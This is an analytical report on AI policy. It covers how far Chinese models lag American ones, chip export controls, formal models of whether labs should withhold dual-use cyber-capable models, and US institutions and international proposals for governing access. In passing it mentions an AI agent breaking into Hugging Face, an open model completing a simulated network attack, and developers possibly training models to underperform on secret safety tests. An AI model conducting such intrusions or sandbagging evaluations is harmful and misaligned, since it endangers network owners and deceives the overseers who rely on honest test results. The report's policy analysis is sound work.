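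The evaluators ran the closed models without their usual safeguards, so the scores also overstate the gap for a criminal with an ordinary account. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the same criminal can now use every capability the evaluators measured in that model.

### What the lag figures leave out

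A lag of four or seven months describes only the best model someone can obtain. How much work they can do with it depends on how many chips they have. A ministry that wants a model to read every intercepted message, or a company with a hundred million customers, needs many chips running all day. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China needed at least 431,000 H100-equivalents to serve its AI users and about 128,000 to train models. These figures depend on guesses about how busy the chips are, but serving users would still take more compute than training even if the estimate for serving were two or three times too high.

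Moonshot ran into this limit after it introduced Kimi K3, one of the world's best open-weight models. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that the company nearly reached its server capacity and stopped taking new subscribers while it added more capacity.

Cyberattacks are an exception because each one needs little compute. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt to attack AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. Ten thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460,000. Limits on chips may therefore greatly slow China's use of AI across its economy and armed forces but barely affect a hacking group.

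The figures also measure model capability, which may not be China's first priority. Chan argued in testimony to Congress that scarce compute and capital, along with government policy, have led Chinese companies to concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and robotics. A country could be seven months behind on Epoch's index and still be ahead in using AI in factories.

### Did the controls fail or buy time?

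China's models are only months behind America's, although China has a small fraction of the compute, and several of the best Chinese models were apparently trained on chips the country was not supposed to have. The argument that chip controls failed is based on these facts. The argument that the controls bought time is based on China's shortage of compute. King thinks they are working on the whole, because the compute China owns in 2026 will be less than 5 per cent of America's. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's inability to catch Nvidia is a reason to keep the controls.

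Whether the controls worked depends on what would have happened without them, which the lag and the shortage alone don't show. Critics would need evidence that China would be about as far behind anyway, or that the other routes supply enough compute for the military uses the controls target. Supporters would need evidence that the lag would otherwise be shorter, and that the delay outweighs any help the controls gave Huawei. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show how large the lag was before them.

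IFP's figures allow a rough guess at how much of the lead comes from the controls. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if they contribute equally to a 13-month lead, each accounts for about three months. If distillation cancels half of the lead, each accounts for a little over a month and a half. China's largest technology companies spend about an eighth to a seventh as much as their American counterparts, so if they could buy chips freely, the compute gap might be around eightfold instead of 16-fold. The controls would then account for one doubling, or about two to three months of the lead.

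This calculation uses a year's spending as a guide to training compute, and Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. But it suggests that the controls have had a modest effect on how far the best models lag. The controls probably have a larger effect on how many people and organisations can use those models, because distillation does not reduce the number of chips needed to serve each user.

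The November 2026 rule could provide better evidence if BIS enforces it. Most of the known rented chips are at a few sites, so researchers can track how much of that supply disappears. If Chinese developers then fall further behind over the next year or two, compute was holding them back. If the lag stays the same, either they found other chips or their models depend less on compute than supporters of the controls believe.

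Even if officials could measure the delay, they would not know whether it was long enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China how far ahead the United States needed to be. None had a clear answer. A few months might be enough to repair software before attackers get a new hacking tool, but reorganising an army around AI would take years.

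## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Holding back a model gives defenders time to repair software only if they can use that model, or one like it, while attackers cannot. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. The models refused, and Hugging Face blamed safeguards that mistook the evidence for a hacking attempt. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself.

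The preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes mathematically who loses time when a laboratory withholds a dual-use model. It compares four policies. Under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first policy, selected defenders get the model early and everyone gets the weights later. Under the other two, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or with minimal restrictions.

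### Two waiting times

While the laboratory withholds its model, others look for substitutes. Capable adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or download a foreign model. A defender such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has fewer of these options. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ_S for capable adversaries and λ_D for defenders, so the average wait is 1/λ. At the baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, capable adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years.

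Access now usually matters more than access later, so Commey discounts future time at a rate ρ. A group's expected discounted access under restriction is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With ρ = 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for a group that had the model from the start.

We can think of ρ as the yearly rate at which the capability stops mattering, perhaps because something better replaces it. Then λ/(λ + ρ) is the chance that a group finds a substitute before that happens, and 1/ρ is how long the group can then expect to use it. Both groups have the same 1/ρ, and a faster search raises the chance of finding a substitute in time. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders, on average, exactly when adversaries search faster (λ_S > λ_D). With the baseline rates, defenders would still find a substitute first 42 per cent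 of the time.

### What release adds to each group

After one year of restriction, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at the start would have given access to everyone in both groups, an increase of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

These figures treat the model as equally useful to adversaries and defenders. In Commey's baseline, it is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), and after one year release adds 0.43 units of capability to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders. Over periods shorter than about seven months, adversaries gain more. A government that expects a crisis within half a year could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about release from one that is planning for several years.

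Defenders may also find substitutes for a withheld model faster than adversaries do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that the main defenders against some kinds of misuse are large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and may be the most likely to make a discovery independently. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders' after one year.

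A third group, opportunistic attackers such as petty criminals, has the most to gain from release. They have little chance of stealing a model or building a substitute, so a public model gives them almost all of its capability as something they could not otherwise get. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls into this zone depends on what is released. A research paper mainly helps experts, while trained weights help people who could not afford the training.

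### A head start for defenders

A laboratory can try to favour defenders by letting them use the model first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access, which means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber skills so that defenders benefit most. It concedes that adversaries might still use open models just behind the frontier or steal advanced ones, and that some, such as Chinese intelligence services, might develop their own.

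Early access protects nobody until defenders have found flaws, written patches and installed them. Commey counts a head start as real only if they do so before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the early-access window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat the adversary if the window never closes. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

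Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the window also lasts six months (τ = 0.5). With λ_S at 0.95, the fraction is 0.68 and the bracket is 0.77, so the chance of success is about 52 per cent. The formula is Commey's Proposition 5, but the paper's baseline assumes slightly faster defenders (μ = 2.5), whose chance would be 60 per cent. With μ = 2, even a permanent window would give defenders only a 68 per cent chance. If defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months, a one-year window gives defenders an 11 per cent chance.

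*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders in more detail. An attacker must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users still have to install. Each side attempts one step a week. Under the paper's estimates for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an attacker using it needs about seven weeks on average, and a defender using it needs about ten to ship the patch. An attacker who has only the previous model, Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview would usually ship the patch before the attacker finished.

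Giving both sides a better model does not remove this disadvantage for defenders. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview in simulations, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving defenders the new model first was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations, depending on the models compared. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days.

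That length is only a rough guide. The success rates come from GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and interpreted published test results. Landolt and colleagues also had to assume what a delay costs the laboratory, and they used an industry average of 63 days for how long users take to install patches. They assumed that attackers cannot find a substitute during the window, but at Commey's illustrative rate, an adversary would have a 35 per cent chance of finding one within 168 days.

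Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release, which shows that selected defenders can act in time. But browsers are an easy case because they usually update themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe note that fixes spread much more slowly when people have to replace hardware or change their habits. A programme that includes the largest software companies may still leave out the organisations that need the most time to apply fixes.

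Defenders can also use the delay without having the model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to train infrastructure operators, prepare for recovery from attacks or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, but the delay does little good if nobody makes such preparations.

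### Why release can still be worse

Faster adversaries weaken the case for withholding a model, but they do not make release the better policy. Commey's full comparison also includes opportunistic misuse, the loss from being unable to recall published weights, and wider benefits such as privacy, competition and local control. The table's units are arbitrary, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | Wider benefits per year | Opportunistic misuse per year | One-time loss from release | Score |
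|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first, then safeguarded weights | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38, on release | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights now | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted weights now | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

Safeguards improve the result even though capable adversaries can remove them. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective. If there were little misuse to deter, the harm to defenders' work could outweigh the benefit, and minimally restricted weights might be better.

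Release also scores well partly because of the benefits Commey assigns to it. If safeguarded weights brought only the same yearly benefits as controlled access, their score would fall to about −1.85, below that of controlled access. The best defender-first window in the baseline is 1.72 years, but this is close to Commey's two-year maximum, so it is not a recommendation.

In a simpler version of the model, Commey derives the speed of substitution at which open release overtakes controlled access. Suppose release would be worse than control if the adversary could never find a substitute. Divide that disadvantage by the total harm the model would let the adversary do if it had it from the start, and call the result θ. Release becomes the better policy once λ_S exceeds

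ρθ/(1 − θ).

With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, which corresponds to an average wait of almost three years. With θ = 0.9, it is 3.15, or an average wait of less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, release is worse than control no matter how quickly the adversary finds a substitute. If θ is zero or less, release is at least as good as control even when the adversary has no other route.

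### How much depends on the assumptions

None of the baseline numbers are measurements. To see how much they matter, Commey varied thirteen of them together in 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 per cent of combinations, the defender-first policy in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded weights.

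Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of the combinations with the slowest adversaries and 12.9 per cent of those with the fastest. The level of opportunistic misuse made a larger difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. A laboratory that wants to justify a restriction therefore needs evidence about opportunistic misuse as well as the speed of adversaries.

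Deployment time also matters. In Commey's baseline, everyone can use published weights immediately, but in practice a large model may need dozens of chips and skilled staff, and a hospital that cannot run the weights gains no protection from their release. When Commey added delays of up to nine months, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first policy only if defenders put the model to use sooner than capable adversaries did.

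### Marginal risk

Commey builds on an older argument that we should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say that an analyst making this judgement should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, estimate how much risk the open model adds, consider how defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined left some of this out.

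The answer can differ between harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce and which were hard to defend against.

Kapoor and colleagues made their judgement about software flaws in early 2024, long before an open model completed a simulated network attack. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Commey treats that assumption as something to measure, since controlled access may keep the best tools from many defenders. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is incomplete as a guide to release decisions because it does not weigh marginal risks against benefits. According to *Frontier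 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

Small marginal risks can also add up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge in 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and other open models did about as well. By that comparison the release added little risk, but the next developer could then measure a slightly more dangerous model against gpt-oss-120b. If twenty releases each raised the risk by 5 per cent, together they would multiply it by more than 2.6. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly, and recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will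 tolerate.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to researchers' common argument that publication does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons this way, they all publish, and each can use the others as its excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey instead counts competitors' releases among the ways an adversary can get a substitute for the withheld model.

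How much weight to give competitors' models probably depends on who the competitors are. American laboratories could agree on a common rule, or their government could impose one, so they should not use one another's releases as an excuse for their own. Neither the laboratories nor the government can bind a Chinese developer in the same way, so an estimate that ignored its models would overstate what an American restriction achieves.

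### When the adversary is a state

If a state already has a substitute through theft, a foreign release or its own research, withholding another model does not reduce that state's capability, so the restriction has to be justified by the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents. In Commey's baseline, the score of controlled access would fall from −1.46 to about −1.95 if the adversary had a substitute from the start. Safeguarded release would stay at −1.11, and would narrowly beat controlled access even without its larger yearly benefits.

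But this argument holds only if attackers have an adequate substitute, and a model that can find software flaws may be unable to carry out a whole attack. Shevlane and Dafoe also caution against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A restriction can still stop the many others who have less talent and computing power.

Toner argues that restrictions are better suited to great-power rivalry than to stopping terrorists. A given AI capability gets cheaper over time, so keeping it from terrorists would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. States competing over the newest models, however, still need very large clusters of chips, so chip controls may hold back a state more than withholding any one model would.

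Rivalry also changes what a government wants from a release. Commey's measure of harm already depends on the gap between adversaries and defenders, but Commey counts the wider benefits in full, even if some go to a rival's economy. A government may care only about its lead, like the players in the research race that Mladenovic and colleagues modelled. Suppose a release is worth 6 units to the United States and 8 to China. The total gain is 14 units, but the American lead shrinks by 2, so an American official who cares only about that lead might withhold a model that would make both countries better off.

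States can also invest in finding substitutes. In an extension of Commey's model, each group chooses how much effort to put into the search, and puts in more when access is worth more to it. A state that expects AI to decide a war would probably put in far more effort than a hospital, which is one reason to expect λ_S to exceed λ_D. However, the adversary in Commey's model does not search harder when restrictions tighten, whereas China appears to have searched harder in chips after the United States banned sales to ZTE. If restrictions on models had the same effect, each would delay the rival less than the one before, because the rival would keep the laboratories and staff it had built up in response to earlier restrictions.

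Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. Tests of public models show how far open models trail closed ones, but not how long an intelligence service needs to get an equivalent model. Commey lists that time among six quantities that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues assume that defenders can see exactly how far the attacker has progressed, and argue that this assumption does not change which policy is best. Against a classified programme, defenders might not know whether their head start had ended.

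An intelligence agency with early access to a model may also keep the flaws it finds secret so that it can exploit them. The NSA, reportedly a user of Mythos, both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. Any flaw it kept for spying would stay unpatched in American hospitals and companies, and a rival with a substitute model could find it too.

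## Which institutions decide who gets access, and what checks them?

The US Commerce Department issues most of the decisions about who abroad may have advanced chips and models, but other parts of the government may make them. When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its November 2026 rule on rented chips, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, were responsible for the text. Courts and Congress have so far done little to stop such decisions before they take effect. Several proposals would give some of this power to inspectors, alliances or treaty bodies.

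### Who decides in Washington

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology, and what happens to them abroad afterwards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power over dual-use items. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications, and can appeal disagreements to more senior officials and finally to the president. A committee of the same four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote.

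The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre that assessed Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. CAISI can report that a model is dangerous but cannot forbid its release. Executive Order 14409 gave the classified test for "covered frontier models" to the NSA instead, so two departments now judge how dangerous a model is. The order created a voluntary framework, although Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes it as requiring developers to give the government their newest models before release. After the events of June 2026, developers may see little difference between a voluntary framework and a requirement.

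In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon as vice chairs, so none of the force's four leaders works for the Commerce Department.

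The force has 120 days to report to Trump on risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Under its reported charter, it is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. The force can recommend this requirement, but only Congress can make it lasting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative.

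Michael's role could make the force more powerful than its advisory status suggests. He led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he has also said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". He can therefore threaten developers' access to foreign markets while negotiating with them on behalf of a customer, the Pentagon.

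Companies still make most everyday decisions about access. Anthropic chooses which countries to serve, Nvidia chooses which customers get scarce chips first, and cloud companies choose their customers. The government usually sets limits on these choices, though in the summer of 2026 it also became involved in choosing individual users.

### The rule BIS did not want to own

BIS issued the November rule in the name of its head, Jeffrey Kessler, but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Padilla thought it might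 indicate a breakdown in coordination between agencies.

The split had become public over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put it on the Entity List. If the Treasury had a vote in the case, it could have joined the Pentagon and the State Department to outvote Commerce and Energy. The months without a listing suggest that Commerce's control of the process gave it more influence than its single vote did.

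Bessent later played down the disagreement, telling CNBC on 20 November that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the rule may be harder to enforce because it depends on one president's instructions and because BIS, which still has to decide the licence applications, did not write it.

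### Does the law cover rented chips?

The 2018 Act covers items, and a company that rents out computing power does not send its customer an item, as BIS used to advise. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS may control. BIS supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers from this that the agency thought it needed the extra authority.

The best argument for the rule is that the Act also covers transfers inside a foreign country, which it defines to include a change in an item's end use or end user. If a Malaysian data centre stops serving local banks and starts training models for a Chinese developer, the use of its chips has changed even though they haven't moved. BIS treats that change as a transfer that needs a licence. It also controls the original shipment if the supplier knows that the chips will serve such customers, which is a familiar kind of end-use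 control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies to American parts in foreign-made equipment, however small their share.

The argument is weakest for data centres that already served Chinese customers before the rule. Their chips were abroad, and neither the use nor the user has changed. BIS tells these operators to obtain a licence within 90 days, but WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS could reply that much of this business was already illegal under its reading of the 2023 rule. National Law Review mocks that reading as retroactive, since BIS had not enforced it before.

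Congress could settle the question. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024 and another in January 2026, but the Senate has passed neither. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. Until a law passes, a company that BIS tries to fine could argue that the agency had no power over the service. Most companies probably won't take that risk, because BIS could refuse them chips in the meantime.

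### What the checks have stopped

**Courts** have been the strongest check, but they are slow, and a short shutdown can do its damage before they hear the case. Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic four weeks after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it, which probably saved the company a great deal of revenue. The appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep its own supply-chain designation. In the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick withdrew his order after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

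The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which companies challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to rely on the Constitution or show that BIS clearly exceeded its powers. Anthropic's victory over the Pentagon shows that a company can win in court, at least where officials have left evidence of retaliation. The Cato Institute's claim that a company cannot turn to the courts when the government gives no public reasons is therefore too strong. But a company facing a secret order with a plausible security reason would have a much harder case.

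**Congress** has obtained information about access decisions more often than it has changed them. A House committee published the number of chips the administration had approved for China, and members of both parties asked Lutnick to explain the June order. Congress failed to pass the authority over remote access that BIS wanted, and the administration went ahead without it. Congress could still write the limits into law or block money for enforcing the rule, but if Trump objected, it would need enough votes to override a veto.

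**Published criteria** exist for chips but mostly not for models. Any exporter can calculate whether a chip or a data centre passes BIS's thresholds, and the public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the rule also gives BIS a new power to tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items. For models, the NSA's threshold is classified, and the government has published no test for becoming a trusted partner.

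Officials have a reason for some of this secrecy. When BIS published a limit on the speed of links between chips, Nvidia designed the A800 to fall below it. A developer that knew the exact cyber test could likewise train a model to do poorly on it. The government could keep the test questions secret while publishing who decides, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. Cato complains that the government has published none of these, and that a president could therefore punish a developer for political opinions in its model's output by calling the model a security risk.

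Companies that signed the voluntary accord in September 2026 have until the end of the year to hire an auditor, so neither the accord nor its auditors have had time to stop anything. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports Kupor's suggestion that auditors could report to a company's board while officials keep the power to verify the results and enforce the rules. Verification by officials would matter because auditors who depend on the company for their fees may be reluctant to report serious faults. But Cato notes that nobody has said which agency will judge whether companies kept their commitments, or what counts as a failure. An audit of safety controls would also do little to show whether a company had excluded a customer fairly.

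**The companies' own governance** has changed who gets access in several cases, such as Anthropic's Mythos preview and the full cyber functions of OpenAI's Astra. Both companies have unusual structures meant to protect a public mission. A trust can appoint most of Anthropic's board, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. Insiders can use these structures to restrain management, but a hospital or foreign university that a company turns away has no right of appeal to the trust or the foundation.

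### China and the European Union

Beijing has more direct control over its developers. Companies must register many public AI services with the cyberspace regulator before offering them, and the commerce ministry decides which technologies need an export licence. Officials also restrict imports informally, as when they told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20. Businesses can comment on draft rules, including the October proposal on model exports, but Chinese courts are unlikely to overturn a security decision. Still, China's AI companies have wanted more American chips than their government would let them buy.

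The European Union has clearer legal powers but less to withhold. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of the most capable models, evaluate the models, fine the developers and, if the risk is serious, order a model off the European market. Developers can challenge these decisions before the EU's courts. But no European law can make an American company supply a model that the US government has told it to withhold. Fried reports that the French government's advisory council on AI called the June shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch". ASML's machines are the EU's best source of leverage, but the Dutch government issues the export licences, not the EU.

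### Are governments mainly trying to control the companies?

A theory in international relations explains these measures mainly as a reaction to private power. A few companies control the chips, data centres and models that everyone else needs, and set the terms for using them. International trade rules were written to restrain governments and barely cover such companies. Governments therefore reassert their authority, either alone, through export controls and bans, or in selective alliances that bring the companies into state plans. The United States and China combine trade restrictions with support for their own industries. Gulf states offer money and energy in return for a place in another power's bloc, and the EU uses access to its market to spread its rules.

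The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this theory well. Fried argues that the central issue was who may define terms such as "autonomous weapon" and enforce those definitions during a crisis. If every supplier had its own rules, a military operation could satisfy one company's policy and violate another's. A supplier that can suspend service also has leverage over the state, whatever its ethical reasons for doing so.

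The theory fits the chip controls less well. BIS based them on the buyer's nationality and explained them in terms of military advantage. The November rule exempts American cloud companies from the new licence requirement for shipments to five countries, so it strengthens some of the companies whose power, according to the theory, worries the government. Governments do sometimes restrain companies and sometimes recruit them, as supporters of the theory could answer, but if they treat both favours and punishments as evidence, almost no policy could count against the theory.

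Domestic policy would better show whether a government is more worried about private power or foreign rivals. A government worried mainly about private power would limit its largest companies even where no foreign rival was involved, for example by splitting cloud businesses from model developers or forcing companies to serve all customers on equal terms. The United States has so far preferred voluntary commitments, which suggests that rivalry with China is the stronger motive there. In Europe, the two motives are hard to separate because the dominant companies are foreign.

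### Rules, inspectors and a treaty on chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions in *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025), all based on the control of compute. The first is **domestic regulation** above a compute threshold. Developers would assess the risks of a large training run and get approval for it, data centres would report how customers use them, and a regulator would have to clear a model before release. Most small developers and universities would not need permission, but the public would get the most capable models later.

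A country that regulates alone may let a rival catch up at a dangerous moment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulated a leading country that limits its own monthly risk while a follower races. The limit made a catastrophe in the leading country less likely but raised the chance of one somewhere in the world, because it slowed the leader late in development, when both countries' systems were already very capable. The result depends on assumed numbers, and rules that spread the delay more evenly did not have this effect.

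Belfield's second institution, an **international AI agency** modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, addresses the problem of countries regulating alone. It would monitor national regulators and certify those that met a common standard, which would give foreign customers and governments some reason to trust a country's models. Inspection would be harder than for uranium, which can be weighed, because AI inspectors would have to examine software and data that also contain commercial and military secrets. The more a country had to hide, the less willing it would be to admit them.

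The third is a **Secure Chips Agreement**, Belfield's equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. This could give countries such as Malaysia and Brazil more access than they have now, because they could qualify by meeting a standard instead of winning the US government's favour. The agreement would work only while a few countries controlled the supply of chips. China has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips it is learning to replace with its own, and it could sell Huawei chips to other countries that refused inspection.

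Fourth, the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a **public-private partnership**. Allies would own part of the result, which would give them a stronger claim to it than customers have. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate and secure than one run by a single company or state. But the clusters would need American chips and probably American companies, and the June order made no exception for allies. Partners would need copies of the weights, or a veto over any suspension, to be sure of keeping their share. China would also have reason to see the project as an alliance against it.

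### Deterrence, a national project or a cartel

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that no major state would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. States would threaten to disable any project that seemed close to achieving it, first with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. It proposes combining this deterrence with non-proliferation, under which governments would track every advanced chip, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards on hosted models. These controls would let the great powers keep their AI industries while giving terrorists and unreliable states as little access as possible.

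This kind of deterrence requires a state to recognise a dangerous project in time and to agree with its rival on the limit. Recognising one is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, because a training run that is about to produce a decisive advantage may look like any other. A state might therefore strike too late, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model. States could also hide their projects or spread them over many sites, which would make threats to attack them less credible. Supporters reply that states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects with or without a written doctrine, so it is better to agree on the limits in advance.

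A **single state-led project** would try to win the race before such a standoff developed. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AI as capable as humans. The government could pool the best researchers and chips under military security, which would make model weights harder to steal and allow safety staff from competing companies to work together. Domestic access would narrow sharply, since the armed forces would come first and the project could take chips that private companies now use.

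Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* by starting from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. If so, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. The winner might also lose control of the system, or use it to escape democratic control at home. Both countries may therefore prefer mutual restraint, if each trusts the other.

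Whether a government prefers restraint to a race depends on how likely it thinks it is to win and what it expects its rival to do. Suppose, for illustration, that it values lasting mutual restraint at 50, victory at 100, and a race that ends in war or loss of control at zero. If it thinks a secret race has a 30 per cent chance of success, racing is worth 30 and it prefers restraint. At 60 per cent, it would race. If it expects its rival to race anyway, its own restraint might be worth only 10, and it would race even with a 15 per cent chance of success. Restraint therefore requires leaders who take the danger of losing control seriously and some way to verify what the other side is doing.

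The leading states could also form a **cartel**, as the two superpowers partly did with nuclear weapons. The United States and China would keep their own frontier models but jointly deny everyone else the strongest chips and weights, and punish any supplier that broke the ban. This might be easier than mutual disarmament, because neither would have to give up its own models. Smaller states would lose the most. Today a government that dislikes American terms can download Qwen instead, and a cartel would remove that option. It would also leave two governments in control of a technology used in every industry. Each would be tempted to supply its allies in secret.

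### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The existing US-China talks are much more modest than any of these proposals. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes Trump on the limits of cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, whereas Epoch AI's tests suggest about seven months.

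Before the next meeting, Bessent said that the US and China would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods might help both countries recognise the same dangers without exchanging models or chips.

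The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi also called for closer coordination on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that, as a result of the meeting, neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement.

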